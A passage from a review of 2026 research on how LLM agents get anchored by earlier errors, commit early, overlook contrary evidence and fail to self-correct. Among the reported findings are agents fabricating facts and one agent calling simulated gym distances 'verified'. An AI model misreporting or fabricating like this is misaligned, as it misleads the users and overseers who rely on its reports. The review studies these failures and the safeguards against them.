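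Their answers also became more uniform. Nam and colleagues measured this by entropy, which is 2 bits when a model spreads its answers evenly over four options and 0 when it always gives the same one. For Qwen3-4B, entropy fell from 0.78 bits to 0.07 after five planted answers. It also fell when the planted answers were correct. If such a model gives the same reply many times from the same context, that is therefore poor evidence that the reply is right.

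The repeated version is artificial, since few people ask a question five times and accept the same answer each time without comment. But it resembles an agent that keeps trying one failed approach after lock-in.

Some of the damage may come from having any related statement in the context, even a true one. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a false statement cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions from 79.4% to 22.4%, but true statements and the model's own earlier answer also lowered accuracy. Studies that compare a wrong context with an empty one may therefore overstate the effect of the error itself. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing wrong histories with correct ones of the same length.

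### Rejecting a wrong draft

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would resist a planted error if told to check for one. The study used 11 models and eight tasks covering mathematics, science and general knowledge questions, code, and a number puzzle. The researchers gave each model a problem with one or two wrong solutions, and told it to go through each solution step by step, judge whether it was correct, and then write a correct one.

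The drafts were plausible because they came from the three open-weight models that did best on each task. Cheng and colleagues also kept only problems that those models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Incorrect drafts typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points in mathematics, and often by more on other tasks, compared with solving the same problems from scratch. Correct drafts generally raised accuracy, so the extra text alone can't explain the loss.

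The Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, illustrates what carries over from a draft. With 8, 4, 7 and 1, a wrong draft might be $(8-4)\times(7+1)$, which makes 32. Two correct solutions are $(8-4)\times(7-1)$ and $8\times(7-4)\times 1$. Each expression can be drawn as a tree with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the forks. The *tree edit distance* between two expressions is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns one tree into the other. The first solution is one relabelling away from the draft, and the second is much further away.

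By this measure, the models' answers were closer to the wrong draft when they had seen it than when they started from scratch. This remained true when Cheng and colleagues removed an instruction that allowed models to reuse sound ideas. Closeness isn't itself an error, as the example shows, but a model that stays near a bad draft explores fewer possible solutions.

In these experiments, a wrong draft can do harm in two ways. The model may not notice that the draft is wrong and adopt its answer, or it may reject the draft but still reason along similar lines. To separate the two, Cheng and colleagues repeated the one-draft test with instructions that said several times, in capitals, that the draft was incorrect. The table shows the change in accuracy compared with solving the problem from scratch, averaged equally over the eight tasks.

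| Model | Wrong draft, not labelled | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | −31.8 points | −20.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −16.5 | −18.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | −22.9 | −10.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −21.6 | −6.4 |
| Nemotron-7B | −17.4 | −4.0 |
| Nemotron-32B | −19.5 | −3.1 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that an error signal is not enough to remove the drag, and the right-hand column supports this. But for the Qwen3 and Nemotron models, the label removed more than half of the loss, so much of the original drop came from failing to recognise a bad draft. The averages somewhat overstate how much the label helps. On one of the multiple-choice tests, five of the six models did better with a labelled wrong draft than with no draft, probably because the label ruled out one of the options. On Game of 24, where ruling out one expression helps very little, Qwen3-32B still lost 18 points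 with the label.

OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models behaved differently. GPT-OSS-120B solved 66% of one set of competition problems from scratch, 44% when given a wrong draft with no label, and 25% when the draft was labelled as wrong. It is unclear why the warning made the results worse.

Training can reduce the effect. Cheng and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it judged a draft to be wrong. With a wrong draft in the context, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on one mathematics set and by 2 to 7 points on three others, but it also became worse at using correct drafts. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations with planted mistakes. The models became much better at ignoring such mistakes, particularly on questions about social situations, but the training did not reliably help them improve on their own failed attempts. Ignoring a bad answer lets a model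 do as well as it would have without that answer, but doesn't help it solve a problem it couldn't already solve.

### Taking the model's own words away

If past errors do harm by being in the context, removing them should help. Sinha and colleagues found that it did in the running-total task, where the model stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns. Removing older turns suits this task unusually well because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past.

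In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models answer users' later messages in real chatbot conversations, and varied how much of the conversation was in the context. The strongest model was GPT-5.2. GPT-5 then compared each answer with one written from the full conversation.

| What the model saw | Quality compared with the full conversation |
|---|---|
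| All user messages, with a one-sentence summary of each past reply | Often better |
| Only the last exchange | Often about the same |
| All user messages, but none of the past replies | Slightly worse |
| Only the current message | Much worse |

Much of this is because about 36% of the later messages made sense on their own, so the model didn't need its earlier replies to answer them. But the earlier replies sometimes did harm. One user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model wrote correct code when its old reply was left out, but with that reply in the context, it carried over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug.

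Huang and colleagues call this *context pollution*. A language model that classified GPT-5.2's replies found it in 104 of 729 turns (14%) and in 39% of the conversations. For 96 of the polluted turns, the researchers then replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The pollution disappeared in all 96.

That result rules out length as the main cause, but it is less striking given that a model can't carry over faults from code that is no longer in its context. Some of the faults would also probably have disappeared on a second attempt with the original history, so a fair test would regenerate the replies with that history too. The evidence from mathematics is more direct. When models received word problems in pieces over several turns, they solved more of them with their earlier replies removed, though still fewer than when they saw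 each problem whole.

This treatment can do more harm to an agent than to a chatbot. In a chat, the user's messages contain most of what the model needs to know. In an agent run, the user may write only one message, and nearly everything else the agent knows comes from its own steps and their results. Another risk is that a summary can keep a false conclusion and drop the evidence against it. If someone had condensed the first steps of the wrong-directory run to "entered the repository and created the main branch", the summary would have preserved the mistake without the blank replies that pointed to it.

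A clean context doesn't clean the files, either, as Cuadron and Gupta's coding chains showed.

### Do thinking models escape?

Results seem to conflict for thinking models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. In the running-total task, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues concluded that thinking fixes self-conditioning. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not fix it. But when Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, a single wrong draft lowered the models' scores by more than 20 points on average.

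Since the models come from the same family, the difference probably lies in the tasks.

| | Running total | Wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the context | Bare numbers | A written solution with its reasoning |
| Question it answers | Earlier turns | The one the model must answer now |
| Instruction | Add the next number | Check the draft, then solve the problem |
| Difficulty | One lookup and one addition | Problems that strong models often fail |

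Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning in the running-total task and found that it did not refer to earlier answers. The words from all the earlier turns were still in the context, so a model that could reason before answering could add up their numbers again from the start. The planted errors may have been harmless because the models never used them. In the draft experiments, however, the instructions directed the model to the error.

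The instructions can't be the whole explanation, though. Cheng and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B without asking for a check, and it still did worse with a wrong draft than without one on all three tasks where they tried this. An error can also do harm without an argument to support it. Nam and colleagues planted only a final answer in their problems about shapes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost accuracy even though it could think before replying. They capped its thinking at 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which is not much for a hard problem, so a higher limit might have protected it. Still, the most important factor seems to be whether the error concerns the question at hand.

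Cheng and colleagues' data on self-verification narrow the disagreement further. They took the attempts where a model correctly judged the draft to be wrong and compared its accuracy on those attempts with its accuracy when solving the same problems from scratch. Averaged over the four mathematics sets, Qwen3-32B was 2 points worse after rejecting a draft, Qwen3-8B was about 1 point better, and Nemotron-32B was 5 points better. But GPT-OSS-20B was between 9 and 24 points worse on each set.

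This comparison favours the models, since they are more likely to spot an error in a problem they understand. Even so, it suggests that the Qwen3 results are compatible. In mathematics, these models do nearly as well as usual once they have recognised an error, and they can ignore errors they have no reason to look at. Their performance drops most when they accept a plausible mistake as correct. For GPT-OSS-20B, drag after recognition is a separate problem, and thinking alone does not guarantee against it.

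Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time. A useful experiment would repeat the running-total task with the earlier words deleted, so that a thinking model had to rely on its last answer.

Stronger models lost much less in the draft experiments. With one wrong draft, GPT-5 lost 3 points on average over the four mathematics sets, and Gemini 3 Pro lost 2. But each set had only 10 to 21 problems, which Cheng and colleagues had chosen to be hard for weaker models. Gemini 3 Pro solved 91% to 99% of them from scratch, and a model that finds a problem easy will usually see what is wrong with a bad solution. These results don't show how strong models behave on problems that are hard for them, where a long agent run is most likely to go wrong.

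An agent's situation is more like the draft experiments than the running total, because its earlier steps are part of the task it is still working on and it has to build on them. It also can't always rework the answer from its context, as a thinking model can with a list of numbers. In the wrong-directory run, more thought might have led the agent to doubt the blank replies, but it would have had to run another command to find out where it was.

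## Early commitment and unused evidence

*Commitment* means settling on a belief, plan or answer that later steps take for granted. Agents have to commit constantly to finish a task, but once they have committed, they have little reason to check again. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, reserve the term *premature commitment* for an agent that settles before gathering or using evidence that would have changed its path. To show that a commitment was premature, a researcher has to find out when the agent settled and whether it passed over evidence that mattered, which is much harder to measure than the timing.

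### Making the model answer early

A model can keep discussing alternatives after its answer has stopped changing, so its written reasoning doesn't reliably show when it settled on that answer. Researchers instead interrupt the reasoning at many points and check which answer the model would give at each.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, did this with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had to write several lines before its verdict. At every token before the verdict, the researchers calculated

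$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no}),$$

where $P(\text{yes})$ is the probability that the model would write "yes" if it had to answer at that point. At $\delta = 0$ the two answers are equally likely. At $\delta = 2$ "yes" is ahead by 88% to 12%, since $1/(1+e^{-2}) = 0.88$. The model counts as committed from the first token at which it favours its eventual answer by at least 2 and does not switch again. In four versions of the test, this happened on average 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict became readable. In eight runs of one version, the model committed early to an answer that was wrong. The measure therefore tracks what the model is going to say, whether or not it is true.

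Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, applied the same idea to an agent's actions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to cross a small text maze, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At up to 80 points in the reasoning before each move, the researchers made the model choose one of the four directions. They defined the commitment point as the earliest point after which the model's preferred direction never changed. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the reasoning. In 753 of the 1,276 decisions, the text contained a recognisable statement of the decision, which nearly always came after the commitment point, by a median of 523 tokens.

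The content of the reasoning also changed around commitment. Sentences devoted to reading or reconstructing the maze fell from 68% to 29% of the total, while those devoted to working on the solution rose from 25% to 45%. Reasoning tends to move from reading to solving anyway, but the share devoted to reading fell more than it did around comparison points in other reasoning of similar length. The labels are rough, since gpt-oss-20b assigned them and only 73% of the sentences it labelled as reading the maze matched human labels. The whole maze was also in the prompt, so a model that stopped reading it missed no new information. An agent that has to run a command to learn something would lose more by stopping early.

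Better knowledge of the maze does not seem to have triggered commitment. The model answered separate questions about its surroundings correctly 82.8% of the time before commitment and 83.0% after. Of the 682 times its preferred direction changed, only 14 came with a change in the correctness of any answer. In three cases, it correctly reported a wall in one direction and then chose to walk into it.

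Commitment in this sense is weaker than lock-in. Any series of preferences has a last change, so the method finds a commitment point in every decision, and only in hindsight. The model's preference could also change if the text changed. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence asserting that the second-choice direction was correct, the model switched to it in 62.5% of cases even when its confidence in its first choice had been at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preference in about 10% of cases overall.

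In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found a more abrupt change in mathematics, logic and science problems. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest one-sentence jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. The model often went on to recheck its answer, but this later text had little influence. On one set of competition problems, altering 20% of the numbers in the text after the jump left the answer unchanged in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when the same change was made to the text leading up to the jump.

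Okcu and colleagues used the same model and found that its preference changed gradually, switching six times on average before settling. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model can lean towards one of four directions from the start, but it usually has to work out a mathematical answer before it can prefer that answer. Scalena and colleagues also kept only problems where reasoning had greatly raised the model's confidence, which makes large jumps more likely.

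### Premature confidence

If a model has its answer before it starts to reason, the reasoning may only justify that answer. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stopped models at 11 evenly spaced points, from before the first word of reasoning to after the last. At each point they asked for the answer several times and recorded how often it matched the final one. A steady rise in agreement suggests that the reasoning contributed to the answer, while they call high agreement from the beginning *premature confidence*. They classified a piece of reasoning as premature if the rank correlation between position and agreement was below 0.4.

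They tested two models of 32 billion parameters and had a third model count the logical flaws in each piece of reasoning.

| Test | Flaws, premature confidence | Flaws, gradual confidence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| Law school admission (LSAT) | 5.84 | 4.36 | 1.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 1.1 |
| Multi-step stories (MuSR) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

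The difference is large only on the LSAT questions, where the reasoning ignored evidence 4.5 times as often when confidence was premature. The difference there also held among correct answers, so it does not just reflect wrong answers having worse reasoning.

The correlation is an imperfect measure because it can be low either when agreement was high throughout or when agreement never rose. A model that knows the answer will also be confident from the start. The flaw counts deserve some caution too. One of the study's examples asks which idea a man called James would *not* like. The model wrote that he would probably favour option D, and then answered A. Gai and colleagues count this as a contradiction, but if James would favour D, that is a reason not to choose it.

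Training experiments provide better evidence. Gai and colleagues penalised a small model for reaching the right answer too early, and its accuracy on a hard arithmetic puzzle rose from 19% to 61%. Part of the gain came from also giving failed attempts credit for passing through the right answer. When the penalty applied only to correct attempts, accuracy still rose by 24 points. On mathematics and science questions, the full method typically added 3 to 7 points. Early confidence therefore seems to do some harm, at least in small models on these tasks.

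### Comparing hidden states across runs

Mehta and Datta looked for commitment inside the model instead of in its answers. They had an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires searching for facts, and ran each question ten times. At step 4 they recorded the model's *hidden state*, the long list of numbers it computes internally as it processes a token. For $n$ runs with hidden states $\mathbf{h}_1, \dots, \mathbf{h}_n$, the measure is the average similarity over all pairs:

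$$\text{Sim} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(\mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j).$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. A high value means that separate runs have reached similar internal states.

When a question's runs had more similar hidden states at step 4, their lengths later varied less (a correlation of −0.35). The pattern recurred in two other models and on a second set of questions. But overlap in the documents the runs had retrieved explains much of it. That overlap predicted variability better, at −0.63, and once the researchers controlled for it, the link with hidden states disappeared. There was also no link on hard questions, where the correlation was −0.02.

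The measure did not separate right answers from wrong ones either. Average similarity was 0.90 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.93 for those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference well within chance. However, some of the "wrong" answers were probably right. The groups appear to be based on a strict marking rule, under which the agent scored 70%. Mehta and Datta used a more lenient rule in a later experiment on the same questions, and the standard agent scored 92%, with 89 questions consistently correct. If the groups do come from the strict rule, about half or more of the 21 "confidently wrong" questions would count as correct under the lenient one, which would help explain why the two groups looked alike.

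That later experiment added an instruction at step 3 to commit to one strategy. For comparison, some runs received neutral text of the same length.

| | Standard agent | Neutral text | Instruction to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variability of run length | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

The instruction reduced variability by 28% compared with the neutral text, but the neutral text had itself increased variability. Compared with the standard agent, the reduction was 15% and not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy did not improve, so an agent can become more consistent without being right more often.

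### Why agreement between runs is not enough

Coding tasks provide firmer evidence because answers can be checked against the project's own tests. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 bug-fixing tasks. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, and 44% of its patches were correct. All five of its patches failed on 19 tasks. With 110 successful runs in total, it could have succeeded all five times on at most 22 tasks.

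Mehta argues that the agent was repeating one misreading of the problem. Wrong patches for the same task shared far more code than patches for different tasks. For GPT-5, the overlaps were 36% and 5%. This comparison is biased towards his argument, since patches for different tasks would share little code anyway. Asking the agent to state its interpretation before editing raised its success rate only from 44.4% to 46.0%.

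Runs of the same agent share a model, a prompt and often the same retrieved documents, so whatever misleads one run is likely to mislead the others. Agreement between runs shows that the agent's behaviour is stable, but is not in itself evidence that the answer is correct. Disagreement is more useful as a warning. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), also by Mehta, used consistency between final answers to predict failure and scored between 0.62 and 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the agent's second action predicted failure about as well as guessing.

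### Contrary evidence in 95 failed runs

None of these measures shows whether an agent overlooked evidence that would have changed its mind. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide a task. Most of the tasks were research questions. All but seven of the runs came from Who&When, a public collection whose creators had already labelled the decisive mistake in each run.

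Claude, Anthropic's model, annotated the runs, with a separate instance reading each one in full. It marked the *origin*, the earliest step at which something went wrong in a way that led to the failure. In the 88 Who&When runs, the median origin was 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the origin and the failure becoming visible was 67% of the run. Wrong decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of the origins, and fabricated facts, results or inputs for 26%.

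In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief or action before the failure.

| Contrary evidence before the failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| It was in an agent's context, but no agent mentioned it | 41 |
| Present, but in none of these groups | 1 |
| None found | 27 |

In 32 of the 68 runs, evidence against the error was already available when the agent made it. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

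No human annotated a sample to check Claude's labels. Wang and colleagues did compare the step where Claude placed each error's origin with the step humans had labeled as the decisive mistake. The two matched in 40 of the 88 runs and were within one step of each other in 52. Claude's step was earlier in 37 runs, usually because the plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. The comparison gives some support to Claude's timing of the errors, but the labels about evidence had no similar check.

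The sample also contains only failed runs. An agent that noticed contrary evidence and corrected itself would often have succeeded, so its run would not be included. The 7 in 68 therefore does not measure how often agents use contrary evidence in general. Some runs also ended before the agents could recover. In 55% of the 29 runs of Magentic-One, one of the systems, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then supplied a final answer that no agent had written.

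### Changing the evidence on purpose

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, avoided the selection problem by editing the evidence. They gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell biology, each with a dataset that supported the right answer. In some copies of the datasets they removed the relevant evidence, and in others they reversed it so that the data supported a different answer. They ran the same agents on every copy. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

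After the evidence was gone, the Claude agents reported in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they still gave the original answer. One agent noted that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the dataset and then chose PECAM1 as "the only option left". The format encouraged this by requiring the agents to pick an option. Adding an option for insufficient data more than halved the credit they received for sticking with the original answer.

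Reversed evidence is a fairer test because the data still supported one of the options. The agents followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Keeping the answer could sometimes be justified, since a biologist might reasonably suspect an error in data that contradicted well-known facts. But most runs that kept the original answer did not mention any conflict. When Zhang and Li replaced gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks, the share that followed the reversed data rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently analyse the data, but what they already knew about the genes seems to have made them less likely to follow it.

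*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is a larger observational study that also includes successful runs. The researchers examined agents based on three models in eight scientific fields. In 68% of the runs whose reasoning they analysed, the agent gathered a result and went on without using it. In 71% the agent never updated a belief, and in 26% it revised one after a refutation. A language model assigned these labels too. Agents ignored results more often in routine procedures (82%) than in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%), but an unused result may often be harmless in routine work.

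Agents sometimes give up their initial beliefs readily. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tracked models' beliefs during a search for good experimental conditions and found that the first round of data overwrote most of the initial belief. In that task, the models received new measurements every round and needed them to choose the next experiments. A contradiction buried in a web page or a colleague's message is easier to overlook.

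### Why replanning left the false belief in place

In 29 of the 95 runs, an agent, tool or verifier flagged that something was wrong. Some response followed in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan. None fully removed the error, but four removed part of it.

The count is zero partly because annotators recorded only the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure, which excludes any error the agents had fully repaired. Wang and colleagues did find such repairs. In 11 runs, the origin Claude identified came after the human-labelled error, mostly because the agents had fixed that error and failed because of another.

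The failed repairs followed a pattern in which the agent changed its plan but kept the assumption behind it. In Magentic-One, a lead agent keeps a progress record and can notice when the team is going in circles. It then writes a new plan, but the record shows only that the actions are repeating, not which assumption made them seem sensible. The new plan therefore starts from the same assumption and leads to a similar loop. If the wrong-directory agent had responded to its Git error by trying another Git command, it would have changed its plan while still believing that it was inside the repository.

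*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) reports a similar gap in research agents. Agents that only planned went from hypotheses to tests to evidence, then to more hypotheses or tests, without ever stating a belief and updating it. When a procedure required them to record how each piece of evidence changed each belief, they revised their beliefs in both directions.

Rewriting the agent's notes does not guarantee a correction either. *KEEPER* (2026), a study of agent memory, describes an agent whose notes recorded that it was in a bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. It corrected the room in its notes but kept the false claim about the pot, which remained after several more updates. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) calls this kind of persistence *belief inertia*. It reports that agents improve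 when they have to write down their beliefs, check them against the latest observation and update them in a separate step from choosing an action.

### Which controls might have helped

For each of the 95 runs, Claude also judged which safeguards would have detected the error and been able to act on it. Claude could select more than one safeguard per run but could name only one as the most direct.

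| Control | Would have reached the error | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
| Task requirements and limits fixed at the start | 67% | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 38% | 20 |
| Human review | 33% | 0 |
| Tests of the result | 21% | 8 |
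| Saved checkpoints | 1% | 0 |

These are opinions about transcripts, and Wang and colleagues did not rerun any agent with a control in place. The judge's high figure largely restates the finding that 72% of the runs contained contrary evidence, and it depends on the judge recognising what the agents overlooked. The study also does not estimate how often each control would interrupt a run that was going well.

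Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs, by the same kind of judgement. Only one run is credited to checkpoints in the table, presumably because a checkpoint can undo an error but cannot detect it. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, and the annotation is based on the assumption that a restored agent would repeat the mistake. A restart would not fix a garbled task description, but the assumption may be too pessimistic where the agent wrote the faulty plan itself, because a new attempt can go differently, as it did in some of the coding runs that Shen and colleagues restarted.

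## Asking an agent to reconsider its own work

The simplest safeguard against an early mistake is to ask the agent to check its work before it finishes. But the agent may also reconsider answers that were right, and it sometimes changes them to wrong ones. Whether checking improves the results overall depends on how many answers were right and wrong at the start, how often the agent corrects the wrong ones, and how often it changes the right ones for the worse.

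### The arithmetic of a second look

Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $c$ the chance that the second look turns a wrong answer right, and $b$ the chance that it turns a right answer wrong. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)\,c - a\,b.$$

If $a = 0.8$, $c = 0.2$ and $b = 0.05$, then 200 of 1,000 answers start wrong and the model corrects 40 of them, while 800 start right and it spoils 40 of those, so accuracy stays at 80%. If 900 answers start right instead, and $c$ and $b$ stay the same, the model corrects 20 of the 100 wrong answers and spoils 45 of the right ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87.5%.

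Setting the change to zero and solving for $a$ gives the break-even accuracy, $c/(b+c)$. With these rates, a second look helps when the starting accuracy is below that level and does harm when it is above. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, writes the same condition as a ratio, where a second look helps only if $c$ is more than $a/(1-a)$ times $b$. That multiplier is 3 when 75% of the answers start out right and 19 when 95% do. At 95%, a reviser that spoils more than one in 19 right answers does net harm even if it repairs every wrong one.

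The formula only counts right and wrong answers, so it holds exactly for any set of answers that someone marks before and after the agent reconsiders them. The rates depend on the model, prompt and tasks, and a better model may have a lower $c$, probably because its remaining errors are harder. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time repaired 16.7%. At that rate, the DeepSeek model would lose accuracy if it changed more than about 1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

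Each rate also has two parts, which *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) measures separately. A model has to detect an error and then find the right answer to repair it, while it spoils a right answer by wrongly flagging it as an error and then replacing it with a wrong one. A $c$ of 0.2 could mean that the model detects 60% of its errors and fixes a third of those.

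### Why the early results looked better

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, defined *intrinsic self-correction* as a model's attempt to correct its answer without outside feedback. They asked models to answer, review the answer for problems, and answer again. On school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 36.5% after two. The largest drop was GPT-3.5's on common-sense questions, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and being asked to find problems seems to have led the model to choose them.

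Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tests, but Huang and colleagues found that some of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. This meant the model never reconsidered a correct answer, so $b$ was zero and accuracy could not fall. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%, but users can't apply the rule unless they already have the answers.

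Another study had given the model fuller instructions for the revision than for the first attempt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%. They also found that, with nine responses each, a debate between several copies of a model scored 83.0% and a majority vote scored 88.2%.

Accuracy before and after reconsideration doesn't show how many answers a model corrected and how many it changed from right to wrong. Reitich calculated the possible ranges for GPT-4, which had 191 of 200 mathematics problems right at first and 183 after one round. Only nine answers started wrong, so the model corrected between zero and nine and changed between 8 and 17 from right to wrong. With the answer key it reached 195, so it corrected four in that version.

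Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found similar flaws elsewhere. For example, some systems could use a search engine only while revising, although it could also have improved the first answer. The survey found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks that suit it unusually well, such as those whose answers split into parts that are easy to check. Reliable outside feedback and large-scale training did help. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty is producing accurate feedback.

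### The blind spot

A model may leave an error alone because it doesn't know better, or because it doesn't question what it has already written. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version the user's message contains the mistake, for example that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the same sentence opens the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. The *self-correction blind spot* is

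$$1 - \frac{\text{share of answers put right after an error in the model's own reply}}{\text{share put right after the same error in the user's message}}.$$

If a model recovers from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own replies, its blind spot is 65%, because 28% is 65% lower than 80%. The average blind spot of 14 open-weight models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

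Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 12% of the errors in its own replies. Adding "Wait" raised that to 87%, about the same as with thinking switched on. These models evidently had the knowledge to correct the errors. Tsui traces the problem to the training examples for ordinary chat models, which are mostly polished answers with almost no corrections. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, most of them not about mathematics, shrank its blind spot by 76%.

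"Wait" may well help less in everyday use than it did in the test. Every problem in the test contains an error, so the results measure $c$ but not $b$. Models also find their own errors harder to recognise than planted ones. When Tsui moved mistakes that models had really made into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

A small blind spot also doesn't mean that a model corrects errors well. On one set of mathematics problems, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on reasoning traces had a blind spot of almost zero because it recovered only 49% of the time wherever the error appeared.

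### Recovering from a wrong line of thought

Models have more trouble recovering from longer mistakes. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, planted whole passages at the start of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models. Some passages solved an unrelated question or a slightly altered one, and others solved the right question wrongly. Most of the models could tell whether a passage addressed the question when asked, but they struggled to recover when the same passage opened their own reasoning. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92% relative to its original level.

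The researchers read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short unrelated passage. In 29 of them, the model rechecked something, but only a step within the unrelated problem. Agents fail in much the same way when they write a new plan but keep the false assumption behind the old one.

An instruction at the start of the task to look out for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. Placing "But wait, let me think again" directly after the planted passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points when the passage was a wrong solution or a complete solution to the altered question. Accuracy on these problems still reached at most about half its normal level. A reminder seems to work better right after the mistake than at the start of the task, though the two reminders also differed in wording.

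Training may help agents reconsider their work more than reminders do. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared Qwen3.5-27B with a version trained on long terminal tasks, giving each 12 hours for research problems. In one problem, merging three-dimensional scans, the original model scored well on a measure it had designed itself and stopped after 12 minutes. The trained model reconsidered both its method and its measure, and finally scored 27% higher on a hidden test. This is a single example, chosen to illustrate the paper's method.

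A model that learns only to doubt would raise $b$ along with $c$. This happened in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, where training made the model worse at using correct drafts. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) describes a model that learned to recheck inherited drafts and notes. In the paper's published cases, the model corrected another agent's wrong draft but accepted a reliable note without extra checks.

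### Four ways to ask

Requests to reconsider differ in what they add to the model's context, or remove from it.

| Request | What is new |
|---|---|
| "Check again" | More computation, but no new information |
| "Argue for an alternative" | An argument by the same model |
| Reconsider after an outside signal, such as a failing test | Evidence about the result |
| Review in a fresh context | The earlier reasoning is absent |

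### Checking again

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their answers without new information. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found more consistent gains, especially on tasks whose answers are easy to check. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on agent work by having GPT-5.5 review patches for 500 bug-fixing tasks. GPT-5.5 followed written procedures for inspecting assumptions and tracing the code, but ran no tests.

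The rates below follow from the counts or percentages in these studies.

| Model and task | Right at first, $a$ | Repaired, $c$ | Spoiled, $b$ | Break-even accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics (Zhang) | 17% | 35% | 19% | 65% | +25.5 points |
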